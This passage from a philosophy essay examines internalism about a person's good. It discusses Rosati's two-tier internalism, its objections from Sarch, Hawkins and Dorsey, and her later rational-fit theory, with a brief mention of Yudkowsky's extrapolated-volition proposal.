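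The parliament model answers the coherence argument by not requiring anyone who can compare all the lives. As Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge, each member will lack some of the experience needed to compare its own life with the others, and may overvalue or undervalue parts of it. They think this might defeat a definition of a person's good but not necessarily a practical procedure. That seems right, but then the model cannot save full-information accounts, because if the parliament's vote is only a good guide to what is good for someone, something other than the vote must make it good for her.

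A 2023 note in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in the rules of Bostrom's original parliament. If negotiations break down, each member has a random chance of becoming dictator, so a few members who sincerely want to ruin things for everyone else can extract huge concessions. The note is about a parliament representing many people, but one person's possible selves might include an embittered one who wants the others' hopes to fail.

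It is also unclear why the actual person should care how the parliament votes, so the authority argument remains. Yudkowsky's original proposal partly answers this by giving distant selves more power to prevent things than to demand them. By "distance" he means how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. If our unimaginably distant selves placed a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we could not understand, he thinks the AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encourage us to fill our lives with them. This gives people some protection from advisors they cannot understand. But it would also make the AI slow to steer the woman who lacks empathy towards a life of close friendship if she could not yet see the point of one.

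## What must a person's good have to do with what she can care about?

In her argument about authority, Rosati assumed that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about. A year later, in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (*Ethics*, 1996), she asked what kind of connection is required and why we should think one is.

Internalism about a person's good is the claim that something can be good for a person only if she is capable, under suitable conditions, of caring about it. It is easy to confuse with judgment internalism, the claim that anyone who sincerely believes something would be good for her must have some motivation to pursue it. Hawkins (2019) points out in *Internalism and Prudential Value* that if judgment internalism is true, people will be moved by whatever they believe to be good for them, even when they are wrong. Rosati's internalism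 about a person's good concerns what is actually good for her.

### Two-tier internalism

Simple internalism requires only that a person would care about what is good for her under some conditions, whatever they are. Rosati thought this was too weak, because hypnosis or brain surgery could make someone care about almost anything. A surgeon might be able to give a woman a passion for counting her bathroom tiles, but that is no reason to think counting them would be good for her.

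Strict internalism holds that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it in her present state. This is too strong, since she may be drunk, panicking or unaware of something important. Railton's dehydrated traveller does not want clear fluids, but they are still good for him.

So some changes in a person should count and others should not, and it is hard to say which without already knowing what is good for her. Rosati's solution gives the person herself a say. According to two-tier internalism, something can be good for a person only if:

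1. there are improved conditions under which she would care about it for her actual self, while thinking about her actual situation as someone about to step into it; and
2. under ordinary optimal conditions, when she is calm and thinking clearly, she would care about what she would want for her actual self under those improved conditions.

After surgery, the woman might care about counting tiles. But if someone asked her beforehand, when she was calm and thinking clearly, whether it mattered to her what she would want after such an operation, she would presumably say no. The traveller probably does care what he would want if he knew what was wrong with his body, so clear fluids pass the test.

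The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for something to be good for a person. Two-tier internalism is therefore a test for theories of well-being rather than a theory itself. A hedonist and a desire theorist could both accept it while disagreeing about what makes lives go well.

It also seems to invite a regress. If the improved conditions need the person's backing under ordinary optimal conditions, perhaps ordinary optimal conditions need her backing under some other conditions. Rosati answers that people cannot normally reach better conditions than these, so someone who doubts them has no better position from which to judge them. This is a natural place to stop, but a person can be calm, rational and reasonably well informed and still have a narrow outlook, as the woman without empathy does. The test would let her reject improved conditions because of that outlook.

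### Five arguments for internalism

Rosati gave five arguments for some form of internalism. One starts from the fact that a person's judgments about her own good guide what she does. When she decides that a friendship would be good for her, she normally becomes more inclined to pursue it, and internalism offers an explanation of this. But Hawkins's distinction makes the argument look weak. A mistaken judgment guides a person just as well as a correct one, so the guidance may come from believing that something is good rather than from its being good.

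Another argument concerns what kind of property being good for someone could be. If this property had no tie to anything the person could care about, it would be hard to say what made a thing good for her in particular, rather than just good. A third argument concerns justification. Someone who tells a woman that a life of prayer would be good for her owes her a justification, and it is unclear what that could be if she could not care about that life under any conditions she respects. The argument from autonomy starts from the fact that people direct their own lives by reflecting on what to care about. If a person could never come to care about a good, she could not direct her life by it.

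The remaining argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Rosati credited an earlier version to David Velleman, who defends internalism about what is intrinsically good for a person, meaning good for her in itself and not just as a means. The argument goes like this:

1. If something is good for a person, she ought to care about it.
2. If she ought to care about it, she can.
3. So something can be good for a person only if she can care about it.

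Someone who fails to care about her own good seems to be overlooking something that calls for her concern, but she does no wrong by this, so the "ought" here isn't a moral one.

Rosati used the example of LSD to show that the word "can" needs more explanation. Suppose someone could care about a thing only while she was on the drug. In one sense she can care about it, since taking the drug would make her care. But this does not seem to be the ability that "ought" requires. It would be odd to tell a sober person that she ought to care about something because a drug would make her care. The argument depends on an ability she has as someone who thinks about what to care about, and the second condition of two-tier internalism is one way to specify it. If she is indifferent, when thinking clearly, to what she would want on LSD, then her ability to care on LSD does not count.

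This is probably the most direct of the five arguments, but it may use "ought" in two senses. If "you ought to care" expresses a demand, the second premise is plausible, because it is unfair to demand what someone cannot do. But the first is then doubtful, because it isn't obvious that a thing's being good for someone places any demand on her. If "you ought to care" means only that caring would be fitting, the first premise is plausible but the second is doubtful. A joke can deserve a laugh even from a man with no sense of humour. Rosati could reply that a person's good is unlike a joke, because it is supposed to be hers. That seems reasonable, but it relies on the intuition that the argument was meant to support.

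### How Railton's account could pass

The second condition turns the authority argument into a general requirement. It is therefore surprising that Rosati wrote in 1996, a year after criticizing accounts like Railton's, that his conditions seem to pass her test.

The two papers are compatible. The test gives only a necessary condition, so an account can pass it and fail for another reason. If nobody could occupy the standpoint of a fully informed self, as Rosati's coherence argument suggests, a full-information account fails even if people would care what someone in that position wanted.

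The result of the test may also depend on how the improved conditions are described. Most people care, in a general way, about what they would want if they knew more, and being fully informed sounds like simply knowing more. Someone might be happy to defer to a fully informed self until she learned, as the 1995 paper stressed, how different that self would be. So Railton's conditions can seem to pass when described briefly, but fail for some people when described in detail. It would help to know how much of the description the actual person is supposed to know when she decides whether she cares.

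Rosati suggests at the end of the 1996 paper that there may be no single right set of conditions. This would be a difficulty for full-information accounts, which use the same conditions for everyone. It would also make two-tier internalism harder to apply, because nobody could work out the conditions once and use them to check every claim about what is good for people.

### Can any theory meet the condition?

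Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, argues that none of Rosati's five arguments succeeds. He thinks she gives good reasons to regard two-tier internalism as the best formulation of the intuition behind internalism, but he argues that two-tier internalism is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

Hedonism might conflict with Rosati's condition. Hedonists think pleasure is the only thing that is good for people in itself. To meet the condition, for each person there must be circumstances in which she would want pleasure for herself, and she must care, when thinking clearly, about what she would want in those circumstances. A sincere ascetic might not care. Hedonists can't easily make an exception for her, because they don't think her caring has anything to do with what makes pleasure good. Someone who thinks that knowledge or friendship is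 good for everyone has much the same problem.

Rosati could draw the opposite conclusion, that hedonists are perhaps wrong about the ascetic's good if they include in it something she would reject from every standpoint she respects. A hedonist could also add the condition to her theory and hold that pleasure is good only for people who would care about it in the required way, although this may seem ad hoc. But if every otherwise plausible theory violates the condition, the condition needs strong independent support, and Sarch denies that the five arguments provide it.

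### Goods a person has and goods she might have

Hawkins agrees with Rosati that a person's psychology limits what can be good for her, but she thinks Rosati misidentified the limit. Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer. Writing gives Samia no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained. She sees no value in it and does it for the money. Hawkins finds it incredibly hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for Samia now.

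She proposes a condition on goods that a person already has. If someone is aware of a thing, it can be intrinsically good for her at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or has a continuing positive engagement with it, as she does with a friend she values but isn't thinking about. If she is unaware of the thing, it can be intrinsically good for her only if she would have responded positively had she been aware of it. A positive response can be a pleasant sensation, another good feeling or a favourable judgment.

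Hawkins places no such condition on goods a person might have later. Maria, another of her characters, would thrive as a writer if she could get through the excruciating first years. Persevering is a good choice for Maria because of what it leads to, even though nothing about it is intrinsically good for her yet. Hawkins thinks it is too much to expect everyone to feel some pull towards her best choices, because the best choice sometimes requires her to change dramatically.

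Hawkins borrows her first example, Miserable Maud, from Guy Fletcher. Maud is a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. If hedonism is true, her best choice may be to start changing her religious beliefs, but a full description of the pleasures ahead would not tempt her at all. Someone might blame hedonism for this, so Hawkins adds a second example, Miserable Martha, and assumes that many different things are good for people. Martha has recurrent depression, which improves her art. Medication would end the depression and slightly alter her personality. She would be a much less creative artist, but she could have healthy relationships and succeed at other things. Hawkins supposes that Martha's best possible life is one with the medication. Even between episodes, an accurate description of that life may not move Martha, particularly if she can't identify with the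 person living it.

A two-tier internalist could answer that Martha may be cold towards the medication and still care what she would want for herself under ideal conditions. Hawkins replies that these conditions would have to be reliable, so that anyone in them would want what is really good for her actual self, and that everyone thinking clearly would have to accept them as authoritative. She doubts that any conditions are reliable. Even if some are, people disagree about which conditions they would defer to, and many will trust judgments made with incomplete information or faulty reasoning. Martha and Maud might each care about what she would want under the conditions she respects, and both sets of conditions might be unreliable. Hawkins concludes that we should not require a theory of well-being to meet Rosati's condition.

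Rosati can reply that Hawkins describes ordinary optimal conditions as the ones most of us are in most of the time, whereas she means the best conditions that people can normally attain. Someone who knowingly prefers the verdict of poor reasoning may not be in those conditions. This reply would resolve some of the disagreement, but probably not the case of Maud, who may reason perfectly well from her religious beliefs.

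A stronger reply is that someone with Rosati's view can question Hawkins's assumption that the medicated life is best for Martha. If Martha would be unmoved by what she would want under any conditions she respects, that is a reason to doubt that the medicated life is better for her, however pleasant and successful it would be. Rosati's suggestion that there may be no single right set of conditions also makes it less damaging that Maud and Martha would defer to different ones. The disagreement is then about whether there are facts about Martha's good for the conditions to track that don't depend on any standpoint she could respect. The example can't settle this, because Hawkins assumes such facts in setting it up.

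Hawkins's condition also does not solve the original problem with simple internalism. Samia would respond positively to writing after suitable brain surgery, so writing would meet the condition. Hawkins can say that meeting it is not enough to make writing good for her, and that a theory of well-being might rule the case out on other grounds. But Rosati introduced the second condition to deal with this kind of case, and Hawkins does not replace it.

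Hawkins seems more convincing about Samia as she is. Two-tier internalism does not by itself rule out that writing is intrinsically good for Samia while it drains her, because a better-informed Samia might want it for her actual self. Rosati could accept Hawkins's condition as well as her own, and Hawkins allows that there might be two conditions. But the two approaches differ on severe depression. Suppose a man is too depressed to respond to his family's love. Hawkins thinks the love isn't intrinsically good for him then, though his family have strong reasons to keep offering it. Rosati's condition leaves open that it is, since the depression takes him out of ordinary optimal conditions and he might care about the love under better ones. Many people would want to say that the love is good for him even while he is depressed.

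### Does the intuition of fit support the condition?

Much of the appeal of all these proposals comes from the feeling that a person's good should fit her, or "resonate" with her. Dorsey (2017), in *Why Should Welfare 'Fit'?*, observes that almost everyone finds this idea very plausible, but that there is surprisingly little reason to believe it. He tries to begin providing one. Hawkins reports that he thinks the intuition is not enough on its own, because too many other intuitions conflict with it. She thinks he overstates this. In her experience, people who find internalism compelling rarely also find the supposed counterexamples compelling, so the conflicting intuitions mostly belong to different people.

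That may be true, but it won't help persuade the other side. It also leaves a gap between the intuition and two-tier internalism. Samia's job fails to fit her because she gets nothing from it. Whether she would care about the wishes of an improved version of herself is a separate question, and someone could have strong feelings about the job's fit but none about that question. Rosati's best reply is probably that an account of fit has to allow for people who are misinformed or unwell, and so needs some way to tell an improvement from a mere change. Her second condition is one way to do this, but the intuition alone doesn't show that it is the right one.

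### What Rosati put in place of desires

Rosati did not move from two-tier internalism to a theory on which a person's good depends on her desires under the right conditions, though two-tier internalism can look like a step towards one. In "Preference-Formation and Personal Good" (2006), she started from the fact that people have more preferences than they can satisfy. Their money and lifespans are limited, and some pursuits open to a person at twenty are closed to her at sixty. People therefore have to choose among their preferences and rank them, which Rosati saw as part of living as an autonomous being.

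This makes it difficult to infer a person's good from her preferences, because she is still working out which ones to have and which to act on. More information might improve some of them, but she would still have to decide what sort of life to base on them. The worry resembles Rosati's earlier objection about personal ideals.

"Objectivism and Relational Good" (2008) deals with a more basic challenge. G. E. Moore doubted that anything could be a person's own good, as opposed to something good that she happens to possess, and Donald Regan had revived his argument. If they are right, theories of well-being have no distinctive subject matter. Rosati argued that being good for someone is a real relation between a thing and a person. Around this time she also compared this relation to the way one person can be good for another. A good marriage tends to support each partner's sense of her own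 worth, and to enliven her rather than wear her down. An occupation or a pastime might suit someone in a similar way. On this comparison, what a person feels and cares about can matter a great deal to her good, but wanting a thing does not make it good for her, just as wanting to marry a man does not make him good for her.

In *Welfare and Rational Fit* (2020), Rosati calls her view the "rational fit" theory. She sets aside other uses of "good for", such as when something is good for an object because it keeps the object in the condition its users want. In the sense that concerns well-being, she holds that being good for someone is a "reason-giving relation of fit" between a thing and a being who is herself valuable.

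Desire theorists have to explain why anyone has a reason to help a person get something just because she wants it, or would want it with more information. Because Rosati includes the person's own value in her account, she can answer that the person matters and that the thing suits her. This also gives a different answer to a person who hears what her Ideal Advisor wants and asks, "So what?" She can dismiss an imaginary self's wishes more easily than the thought that she is worth caring about and that this life would suit her.

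The hard question for this theory is what makes a thing fit a person. If fit depends partly on what she is able to care about, then internalism may follow from it, and the 1996 condition would describe one side of the relation. If fit doesn't depend on that, a life could fit her even if she were unable to care about it, which Railton and Rosati both wanted to rule out. Rosati has continued to work on how these ideas are related. In a 2019 talk, she presented internalism, resonance and fit as three separate conditions on an adequate theory, and her 2024 curriculum vitae lists an article on the three and a book, *Personal Good*, as work in progress.
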